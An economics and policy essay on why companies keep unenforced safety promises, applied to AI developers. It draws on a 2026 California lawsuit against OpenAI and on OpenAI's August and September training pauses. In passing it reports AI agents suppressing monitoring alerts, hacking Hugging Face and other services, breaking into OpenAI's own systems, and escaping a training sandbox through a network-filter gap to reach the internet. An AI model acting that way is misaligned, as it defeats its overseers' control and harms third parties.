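In early August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI and accused it of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency", in the words of the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Three weeks later Alabama's Attorney General, whose state had joined the coalition, announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California followed with its own subpoena and, in November, a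 lawsuit.

California is suing two OpenAI entities for restitution and for civil penalties of $2,500 each per proven violation of the state's unfair competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000, which may be much less than the other remedies would cost OpenAI.

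Parts of the case rely on what OpenAI itself published. Boone reports that the attorney general cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that publishing a safety problem helps the state build a case.

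But the attorney general also objects to what OpenAI left out. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, about a third at most. By comparison, a little over half of the Norwegian violators confessed. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because the Norwegian firms had a duty to report and OpenAI had no general duty to publish its incidents. Some of OpenAI's incidents may also have been trivial.

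OpenAI probably wouldn't have qualified for full leniency even under the EPA's policy, because it didn't find the incident through its own audit and the EPA excludes violations that do serious harm. The lawsuit shows that disclosure won't protect a company from being sued after a serious attack on somebody else, but it doesn't show that California would punish a company that found a problem early, reported all of it and fixed it before anybody suffered.

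Testing whether disclosure helped or hurt OpenAI would require a similar company that stayed silent and was then exposed. The closest available comparison is with Anthropic and Meta, which disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California's suit names only OpenAI, but since all three companies disclosed, any difference in their treatment can't be a reward for disclosure. It may reflect how much harm each incident did.

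In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or testing and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major lab to ask for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. Under OpenAI's proposal, a serious incident would be conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face but apparently not agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, which the attorney general says has also happened.

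Ziosi also wants California to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. A broader reporting duty would meet the first of Livernois and McKenna's four conditions. For the theory to work, California would also need a much larger penalty for lying, better ways to catch lies, and the power to make developers fix the violations they report. It could copy the EPA's offer to waive fines for firms that find and report their own violations, so that developers would know before an incident what they would gain by reporting it.

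OpenAI had no such offer in July, and no law required it to come forward. Its managers may have expected investigators to identify the company anyway, or thought Hugging Face deserved to know who had attacked it. If the second reason would have been enough by itself, it was an example of intrinsic motivation.

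## Does intrinsic motivation explain compliance?

The third main explanation of the Harrington paradox is intrinsic motivation, meaning that some firms comply because the people who run them think it is right. That may well be true, but it is also an easy explanation to give for any compliance that fines can't explain, so the theory needs a test that it could fail.

### Altruism, self-image and norms

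People can have several reasons for doing the right thing when nobody is looking. Altruists care what happens to others. Some people want to keep believing they are honest or responsible, which economists call a concern for self-image. Others follow norms, doing what their peers or profession consider proper.

Suppose a manager has promised to test every new model for four weeks, and after two weeks she is sure that the latest one is harmless. If she is an altruist, she has little reason to wait. If she prides herself on keeping her word, she waits the full four weeks. If she follows norms, her decision depends on what managers at other companies would do.

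Altruism is a weak reason to keep a promise, so a company that cares a great deal about safety can still have a poor compliance record. When Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026, it argued that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If the company was sincere, altruism helped persuade it to weaken the commitment.

Norms are only partly an intrinsic motive, because people also follow them to avoid disapproval. For example, a researcher might report a bad test result because her colleagues would despise her for hiding it. Her motive would be intrinsic only if she would still report the result when they could never find out.

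### Adding a conscience to Becker's rule

All of these motives fit into Becker's rule as one extra term. The firm complies if

c ≤ p × F + m

where m is the most profit the decision-maker would give up to avoid breaking the rule. This explains high compliance under light fines too easily, because nobody can observe m directly and a large enough m will fit any record.

The theory becomes more useful when it specifies what m depends on. *Green Consumers and Public Policy* (Nyborg, Howarth and Brekke, 2006) models consumers who like to think of themselves as responsible, but feel less responsibility to buy a greener product when few others do. *Environmental Regulations and Social Norms* (Lai, Yang and Chang, 2003) adds social norms to a model of polluting firms.

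Suppose 20 AI developers have made the same promise, which would cost each of them $1 million to keep, and there is no fine for breaking it. Each would pay up to $1.5 million to avoid being the only one to break it, and proportionally less if others break it too. A developer then keeps the promise only if at least two thirds of the others do. If 15 developers start out keeping it, the other five will join them. If only ten do, those ten will stop. The same developers, with the same motivation, can therefore end up at full compliance or none, depending on how many comply at the start.

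A norm like this could produce Harrington's pattern, but one prominent company's retreat could also destroy the norm. By mid-2026 four leading developers had weakened their promises to pause. We'd expect that if a norm were collapsing, but also if they had no norm and were just worried about each other's products.

Penalties can also reduce m, an effect economists call crowding out. The best-known evidence is from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six of them introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have started seeing lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff.

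A fine can reduce compliance if it crowds out more intrinsic motivation than it adds in deterrence. Suppose a manager would give up $300,000 to keep a promise for its own sake. The state then introduces a fine with an expected cost of $100,000. She comes to see the promise as a legal matter and would now give up only $150,000 to keep it for its own sake. Even with the fine, the most she will spend on compliance falls to $250,000. California's SB 53 could have this effect, since its penalties are small for a large developer, but there is no evidence yet that it has. American paper mills complied more after their regulators imposed fines, so any crowding out there must have been weaker than the deterrence.

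### Whose conscience?

A company has no feelings, so m has to belong to somebody who can influence its decisions. A founder with voting control can sacrifice profit for a principle without asking anybody, while a hired chief executive has to justify the sacrifice to investors. A safety researcher may care more than either of them but usually can't hold back a model.

A researcher who cares about a safety promise can complain or leave if the company breaks it, and losing her is expensive if she is hard to replace. Suppose ten researchers would quit over a broken promise and replacing each would cost $2 million. Even a chief executive with no principles would spend up to $20 million to keep the promise. The researchers are intrinsically motivated, but the company only wants to avoid the cost of replacing them, so it would break the promise if it could hide the breach from them.

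### Compliance when nobody is looking

A kept promise is strong evidence of intrinsic motivation only if keeping it was burdensome, outsiders couldn't have detected a breach, and the company expected no reward. If the promise was easy to keep, Becker's rule explains why the company kept it. If outsiders could see a breach, the company may have feared punishment, and if it expected a reward, it had a business reason to keep the promise.

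Very few cases meet all three conditions, so the next best approach is to compare how people behave when they are watched and when they are not.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) compares air quality on monitored and unmonitored days. Many American air monitors took samples only every sixth day, on a schedule published in advance, but satellites measured the haze over the same places on the other days too. The air was about 1.6% cleaner on monitored days. Cities were also more likely to issue air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments were helping to bring the readings down.

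So some polluters behaved better because someone was measuring. The gap is small, but that doesn't show that conscience explains the other 98.4%. Drivers and most factories can't easily change what they do one day in six, and many have probably never heard of the monitoring schedule. The monitors also measured the air over an area, so a single factory had little to gain from a clean reading.

Firms that pollute less than the law allows look like better evidence of conscience. In *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2008) followed 251 large American pulp and paper mills between 1990 and 2004. On average, the mills discharged less than 40% of the oxygen-consuming waste their permits allowed and about 30% of the suspended solids. About 1% of mills were in violation in an average month.

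In the year after a state fined one mill, the others in that state cut their discharges of oxygen-consuming waste by about 6% and of solids by about 8%. If mills had limited their discharges out of conscience alone, a fine on another mill should have made no difference. Mills already far below their limits also made cuts, though generally smaller ones than mills closer to the limit. When Shimshack and Ward randomly reassigned the fines among the mills as a check, the effect almost disappeared.

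A mill well within its limit still risks a fine, because it doesn't fully control what it discharges. Microorganisms break down much of the waste, and a change in temperature or acidity can make them less effective. About half the violations for oxygen-consuming waste came from mills that usually discharged less than half their limit. These mills had good reason to widen their safety margin when their regulator seemed stricter. The same treatment removes solids, so a mill trying to reduce one pollutant would often have reduced both.

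The study is strong evidence that ordinary incentives explain some over-compliance, but it leaves most over-compliance unexplained. The average cut in discharges after a fine was 2.4% of the permitted amount, while the average mill was more than 60% below its limit. The constant threat of fines, equipment that cleans more than the law requires, or pressure from neighbours and customers may account for much of the remaining margin, which Shimshack and Ward didn't try to explain. Conscience is also a possible explanation, but the discharge data don't favour it over the others.

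Surveys give more support to norms. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan surveyed 233 American firms and found that 63% had taken some step towards compliance after hearing about a penalty against another firm. But they concluded that most firms were already complying for other reasons, and that news of a penalty mainly reassured them that compliance wasn't foolish. This sounds much like the norm in the 20-developer example, with fines helping to convince each firm that the others comply.

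Winter and May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, likewise found that Danish farmers' sense of duty mattered alongside their fear of being caught. Surveys like these are useful because they ask people their reasons, which discharge data can't show. But few managers will tell a researcher that they obey the law only because they might get caught.

### Promises that only insiders could check

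AI developers score badly on promises about conduct that outsiders can't see, but mostly because there is no evidence of whether the developers kept them. We know somewhat more about a few decisions because insiders have talked about them.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Keeping this promise would have been expensive, and outsiders could not check whether the team received the computing power. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to a fifth and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

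More than three of the four years remained, and OpenAI could have counted safety work by other teams, so the formal verdict is probably "cannot be determined". The episode still counts against OpenAI as evidence about its motives, because the company seems to have preferred other uses for its computing power when it was scarce and nobody outside could see who got it.

Anthropic's decision to hold back its first model, however, suggests that a developer can be intrinsically motivated to act safely. The company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. That was months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Anthropic may have given up an enormous lead. Few people outside the company knew the model existed, so there was probably little public pressure to hold it back.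 But Anthropic is describing its own decision after the fact, and it may also have doubted that the model was ready to sell. It also hadn't promised to wait, so the case doesn't show that intrinsic motivation leads developers to keep their commitments.

Leike's departure can also be read in two ways. He wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products at OpenAI, and people who leave a powerful job over safety presumably care about it. But he soon joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, so he may not have given up much by leaving. Either way, a resignation is better evidence about the person than about the employer. If the people who care most about safety keep leaving, the remaining staff will care less about it on average.

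### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most advanced models in 2026. These pauses are the best-documented recent cases of a developer slowing itself down.

| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face hack, and early evidence that the Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks | An agent in a training run reached the public internet on September 20 |
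| What stopped | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release | The affected run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold afterwards | At most from September 20 to October 1 |
| Public pressure | An open letter from AI staff, and demands from 15 states | State investigations, and calls from lawmakers and experts to slow down |

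On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had temporarily slowed down to strengthen its safeguards. Smaller-scale training and evaluation continued. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may have required the pause. Under it, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. Forlini reports that this committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's separate framework for its legal obligations probably didn't require a pause, because its risk process covers models OpenAI has deployed publicly and, in some cases,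 internally.

The dates complicate this. OpenAI says it determined on August 7 that Astra might have critical capabilities. If the two-week pause was over by August 18, as the announcement implies, it began by August 4, before the company reached that conclusion. Shepp News reported that OpenAI didn't answer questions about when the slowdown began.

So OpenAI may have stopped before its own rule clearly required it to, which supports intrinsic motivation as the explanation. For most of those two weeks, outsiders probably wouldn't have noticed if it had kept going. The company also says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no total.

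OpenAI may instead have paused to protect itself. Its agents had just hacked Hugging Face and four other services, and a second escape could have been a disaster for the company even if nobody there cared about the victims. OpenAI also got some credit for the pause, which it presented to reporters as proof that it was "pacing model development".

The next pause, in September, came in two stages. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes how an agent that should have had only an offline copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause the rest. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to halt development on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal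 websites.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. The affected run was therefore paused for 11 days, but everything else for only about six if the wider halt began on September 25.

OpenAI stopped the first run before the public knew about the escape, so that decision is better evidence than the wider pause of what the company does in private. But almost any company would stop a run after its containment had failed. OpenAI gave up much more in the wider pause, but it did so on a day when it badly needed to look responsible.

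It is again unclear whether any rule required the wider pause. OpenAI said publicly that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. Once that assumption proved false, the company could hardly claim that its safeguards were sufficient, but it was up to OpenAI to decide whether they were. On September 28, with the pause already under way, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation.

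The federal government wasn't demanding a halt. Condon reports that President Trump said that week that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". That makes federal pressure a less likely explanation, but OpenAI still faced the states, its critics and the danger of another incident. It resumed training in October with tighter security and no internet access for frontier training runs, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

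Both pauses were probably costly, and at least part of each began out of public view, but each may have brought some reward. Self-interest seems enough to explain them, though some of the decision-makers may have had less selfish reasons.

### Letters and boards

By July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for a way to slow AI down (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The published statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,171 signatories, including senior leaders such as Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

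Many signatories would presumably lose money if AI development slowed, which suggests that they are sincere. But signing a letter requires little sacrifice, and the signatories of this one ask the US government to support an international effort rather than asking their employers to keep promises. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If he is right, many people inside these companies have a conscience, but not enough to outweigh the competition. OpenAI's pause soon afterwards was a small exception to his claim.

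Some founders have tried to protect their motives from commercial pressure by giving power to people who don't profit. Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, to eventually choose a majority of its board. A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI's business from the start. These founders may be sincere, but such a structure also attracts idealistic staff and reassures officials. It can also be weaker than it looks, because a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' agreement.

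OpenAI's structure failed its most public test in November 2023. The nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff may have thought he was the best person to carry out the mission, or they may have been thinking of their shares, which they were about to have a chance to sell at a very high price. The board hadn't accused him of breaking a safety promise, so the episode isn't direct evidence about compliance, but it is a reason not to assume that staff pressure always favours caution.

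A better test would be a case in which a board or trust made managers keep an expensive promise they wanted to break, but outsiders don't know of a clear one.

### What the internal records could settle

California alleges that OpenAI kept private most of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents. An investigator with the full list of incidents could make a comparison like Zou's within one company by checking whether OpenAI stopped work as quickly after incidents it expected to stay private as after those it expected to become public.

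Suppose a developer paused work after eight of ten serious incidents that it expected to become public. If it also paused after seven of ten equally serious incidents that it expected to keep private, publicity can't have mattered much. If it paused after only one of the second ten, publicity probably mattered a great deal. An investigator would have to match the incidents by severity, because a worse incident is both more likely to become public and more likely to justify a pause.

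A company that fails to notice a problem could also look as if it doesn't care about it. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If managers saw those signals and carried on, that counts against intrinsic motivation, but if nobody noticed them, the delay is evidence of poor monitoring and only weak evidence about anyone's motives.

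Messages and minutes from before each pause would also help, especially if they recorded what managers thought the pause would cost and whether they consulted lawyers or the press office before deciding. The motives may well be mixed. If the head of safety wanted to stop because the model was dangerous and the general counsel wanted to stop because of the lawsuits, the investigator would have to find out whether the company would have stopped without the general counsel's argument.

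## Reputation, fear of regulation and promises that cost little

A company might have reasons other than conscience to keep promises that nobody enforces. It may have promised only what was easy, it may want a good reputation, or it may hope that behaving well in public will prevent stricter laws. Economists' three main explanations of the Harrington paradox leave out these reasons, which may matter more for AI developers than for factories because the developers write their own promises.

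### Promising only what is easy

Suppose a developer is considering ten safety practices. The cheapest costs $100,000 a year, the next $200,000, and so on up to $1 million. Each is worth $450,000 a year to the developer because it prevents embarrassing failures. The developer therefore adopts the four cheapest, which it would do even if nobody asked. It then publicly promises to follow those four and keeps every promise.

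Suppose a company would follow four of ten safety practices anyway, and promises only those four. Its compliance rate is 100%, even with no inspections, fines or sense of obligation. If a government had instead required all ten practices and enforced none of them, the company would have followed the same four and its compliance rate would have been 40%. A high compliance rate is therefore much less surprising when the company chose the promises.

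To test this explanation, an assessor can compare what a company did before and after it made a promise. If it tested its models for two weeks before the promise and still tests them for two weeks, the promise didn't change its testing time. If it now tests them for four weeks, the promise may have helped, but so may better tools or public pressure. To help separate these causes, the assessor can look at companies that made no promise. If their testing rose from one week to two and a half over the same period, only half a week of the first company's two-week increase could be due to the promise.

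Even this comparison can mislead, because a company may sign when it was already planning to improve. It may also change its conduct while negotiating the promise, so the "before" period has to start before negotiations do.

Outsiders can only roughly check whether a promise changed what an AI developer did. Anthropic had published a safety framework eight months before it promised at Seoul to publish one, so that part of the promise required nothing new. Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs around the deadline, which suggests the promise affected them. But a published framework doesn't show whether a company tests its models any differently, and outsiders have no dated record of the tests. Economists do have a dated record of what companies did in the American chemical industry.

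### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In US polls, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) write in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that the association also expected stricter regulation.

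The code resembled today's AI safety frameworks. It contained more than 100 management practices but didn't require companies to cut pollution by any particular amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that ignored the code, but it never had.

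In a 2000 study, King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, with data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

The firms that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their industry, which seems to contradict the selection theory, since clean firms should find it cheapest to promise to be clean. The code demanded so little that dirty firms could adopt it cheaply too, and they gained more from looking like everybody else, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen".

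Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while other firms sped up. In some of the analyses, members improved more slowly than non-members, but this gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. That second test was weak because few firms joined or left during the period. The association could still easily have presented the code as a success, because the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

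In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried harder to separate the effect of the code from the effect of which firms chose to join. They used the fact that a firm joins with all its plants, so conditions at one plant can affect whether the others become members. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure makes Dow clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has less left to do to meet the code and is more likely to join. That pressure gives it no direct reason to change a plant in Louisiana, so if pollution there changes too, membership is a likely cause, as long as Dow isn't copying the cleaner technology from New Jersey.

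The published study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so this increase was equivalent to losing almost four years of progress. The earlier draft used a smaller sample and focused on pollution per employee. It found increases of 7–9%, and only in some versions of the analysis. The evidence that the programme had no benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much harm it did.

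The code seems to have done much better at preventing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. A different method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its staff, while the neighbours breathe most of the emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) likewise suggests that following safety rules may be in a plant's own interest. If AI developers behave the same way, they will be better at keeping promises that protect the developers themselves, such as stopping thieves from taking their model weights, than promises that mainly protect strangers.

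### What outside certification changed

The chemical companies' code also required them to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about those policies. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, after the association had introduced reviews by other companies, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

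From 2005 the association required each member to be certified by independent auditors every three years. The auditors visited headquarters and plants, but they checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, not how much it polluted.

Third-party certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

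The auditors checked procedure, which may have been the wrong thing to check. The code may also have had little left to add, since the law already covered 75% of its activities in 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues. The first possibility matters for AI because the yearly outside review that Anthropic has promised also covers procedure.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical code with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies check each other's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful. Twice it passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of a shutdown may not have been the only reason for the institute's success. California's attorney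 general could enforce AI developers' promises in a similar way, but SB 53 lets him seek a fine of at most $1 million, whereas the nuclear regulator could close a plant.

### What a good name is worth

Reputation can be added to Becker's rule as another expected penalty. A company complies if

c ≤ p × F + q × R

where q is the chance that people the company depends on learn of a breach, and R is what it loses when they do.

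Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of $500 million would lose 1% of it if customers learned that it had skipped a promised test, and there is a 20% chance that they find out. The expected loss is $1 million, slightly more than the $960,000 the company would lose by delaying a release for a week in the earlier example. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would expect to lose $20 million, also slightly more than a week's delay would cost it. Reputation can therefore restrain a large company that SB 53's fine can't, because the loss grows with the business. But if the chance of discovery is only 5%, both companies would skip the test.

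The loss also depends on who finds out:

- Most **customers** want a model that works, and many will never read a safety framework.
- **Recruits** may hear from friends inside the company about breaches that never reach the press, and a developer that needs scarce researchers can't ignore what they think.
- **Investors** might welcome a shortcut that gets a product out sooner, unless it is likely to end in a lawsuit.
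- **Governments** can reward a trusted developer with contracts or a role in drafting rules, but a defence ministry may prefer a supplier that has promised less.

If reputation is the main motive, a company should keep the promises that outsiders can check and neglect the others. The developers' record roughly fits this prediction, although they did poorly on offering rewards to people who report flaws, and outsiders can easily see whether a company offers them. Perhaps a promise affects a company's reputation only if someone important checks whether the company kept it.

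A company's reputation may also gain more from signing a promise than from keeping it. King and Lenox asked business students which chemical companies they recognised, and found that the better-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care. Members shared the credit for the programme even if they did little, because few outsiders could tell how well each company was performing.

Another problem is that companies in the same industry share part of their reputation. After Bhopal, people distrusted chemical companies that had never operated in India. Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. A developer that cuts corners keeps all the time it saves, but if something goes wrong, other developers share the damage to public trust.

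### Behaving well to keep a law away

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models companies that restrain themselves to prevent regulation. The companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see this and decide whether to pay to organise a campaign for a stricter law. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Finally, the companies make and sell their products.

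Suppose a strict law would be worth $10 million to consumers and a campaign for it would cost them $4 million. They would campaign, because they would come out $6 million ahead. But if the companies voluntarily make cuts worth $7 million to consumers, the law would add only $3 million, so consumers would not campaign. They would be $1 million better off than if they had fought for the law. The companies would gain too if the voluntary cuts cost them less than the law and the lobbying would have.

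If a campaign cost $12 million, consumers would never start one, so the companies could do nothing. If it cost only $100,000, the companies would have to offer almost everything the law would require, and they might prefer to risk regulation. Voluntary restraint is most likely when campaigning is expensive but still possible.

Some evidence supports this theory. American factories' releases of seventeen toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required it. Maxwell and colleagues used estimated membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found lower releases in states with more members. But such groups can also embarrass companies, and the federal government had begun publishing each factory's releases in 1987. This makes it hard to separate the effects of fear of regulation and concern for reputation in these data.

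Experiments show more directly that voluntary programmes can weaken support for a law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry took part. AI safety promises might have the same effect, though the experiments didn't cover them.

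The model depends on companies being unable to undo their voluntary cuts. A factory that has rebuilt its production line can't easily change it back, but an AI developer can quickly rewrite its safety framework. Consumers who dropped their campaign in return for $7 million of cuts could then lose those cuts, and would have to pay to organise again.

If developers make promises to prevent regulation, we would expect them to weaken those promises when the threat of regulation fades. There are signs of this. In 2025 the Trump White House and some Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, and by mid-2026 four leading developers had weakened their promises to pause. But SB 53 also took effect in that period, so the threat didn't simply fade, and stronger competition could also explain why the developers weakened their promises.

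### Why OpenAI asked for a stricter law

OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025. Constantin reports that in August 2026 the company asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing, and that it also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

This was part of a wider change of policy. In 2025 OpenAI argued that state laws would be confusing and too burdensome, according to Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*. A year later it was helping to shape them, and it negotiated over a Californian law on chatbots and young people, then praised the result. OpenAI now calls its approach "reverse federalism". States would pass compatible laws that could later become the basis for a national standard, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*.

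The charitable reading is that OpenAI learned from its mistake. The Hugging Face hack the month before had exposed a gap in the law, and the company proposed a rule that would have covered the attack. A law would also let OpenAI be careful without falling behind its competitors, since they would have to be careful too.

On a more strategic reading, OpenAI was asking the state to require what it was already doing. It was introducing expensive monitoring after the hack, and the amendment would impose a similar cost on its rivals. The proposed definition of a serious incident apparently left out agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems. With several states demanding answers, the company also had good reason to propose a rule before someone else proposed a stricter one.

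OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also personally given tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed state AI laws. In September 2026 the fund was still trying to get such laws overridden (Stan, 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). Brockman's donations aren't OpenAI's policy, but they make it harder to believe that the whole leadership had come to favour strong state laws.

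The hack explains the timing on both the charitable and the strategic reading, but the strategic reading better explains the narrow definition. OpenAI could strengthen the charitable reading by supporting a rule that would newly burden it, such as much larger fines or a duty to report incidents inside its own systems. Keeping the monitoring even though California ignored the request would also support that reading.

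The companies in Maxwell and colleagues' model only lobby for weaker rules, so the model can't explain why a company would ask for stricter rules. It fits better with the case of SB 53, which lawmakers weakened in 2025 after lobbying by the technology industry (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*).

### Promises in a race

Competition can make a promise much harder to keep. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. A careful developer spends resources on safety and moves at speed 1. A careless one spends nothing on safety and moves faster, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out its gains.

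Suppose the prize is 100, carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The table shows a developer's expected gain per unit of time, leaving out the small costs and income along the way. Finishing 1.5 times as fast therefore multiplies the gain by 1.5.

| | Other developer is careful | Other developer is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 0 |
| Careless | 1.5 × 50% × 100 = 75 | 1.5 × 50% × 50 = 37.5 |

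Each developer does better by being careless, whatever the other does. But if both are careless, they get 37.5 each, instead of the 50 each they would get if both were careful. At this speed, the conflict arises whenever the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, carelessness doesn't benefit even the individual developer. Below it, carelessness is the better outcome for everyone in the model.

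Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to be careful. The promise counts only if both make it, and a developer that refuses to make it faces no punishment. If breaking the promise also goes unpunished, the promise is useless, because a developer still earns 75 by breaking it instead of 50 by keeping it. But if an outside institution can cut the violator's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, the careful developer wins the race and the violator no longer gains by cheating. In their simulations, promises backed by punishment made developers safer where carelessness was tempting but harmful, without discouraging risks that the model counts as worthwhile.

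The result depends on several assumptions:

- safety makes development slower and more expensive;
- others can see when a developer breaks its promise;
- the punishment is heavy enough to matter in the race;
- a disaster harms only the developer that caused it.

The first assumption is plausible for AI. The second holds for a missing document but not for a skipped internal test, and a $1 million fine would hardly slow a large developer. The last is the least realistic, because a serious AI accident could hurt millions of people who weren't in the race. If that harm were included in the model, carelessness would be acceptable much less often.

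Competition strengthens the explanation that companies promise only what is easy. Suppose a rival catches up and delays double the cost of each of the ten practices. Only the two cheapest, now $200,000 and $400,000, still cost less than the $450,000 each is worth to the company. The company can rewrite its other two promises before they fall due and still have a perfect record.

The effect on reputation is less clear. Customers who dislike a broken promise can leave more easily when they have several good models to choose from. But customers may also leave a careful developer for one that releases a better model first. Competition is more likely to reward safety if customers can tell which developer is safer.

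Companies find it harder to prevent a law when they have more competitors, because all of them benefit if the law fails, including those that did nothing to stop it. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies can prevent regulation in a wider range of cases if they coordinate their voluntary efforts. If they can't coordinate, a developer that wants to be careful may be better off with a law, since its rivals would have to obey it too.
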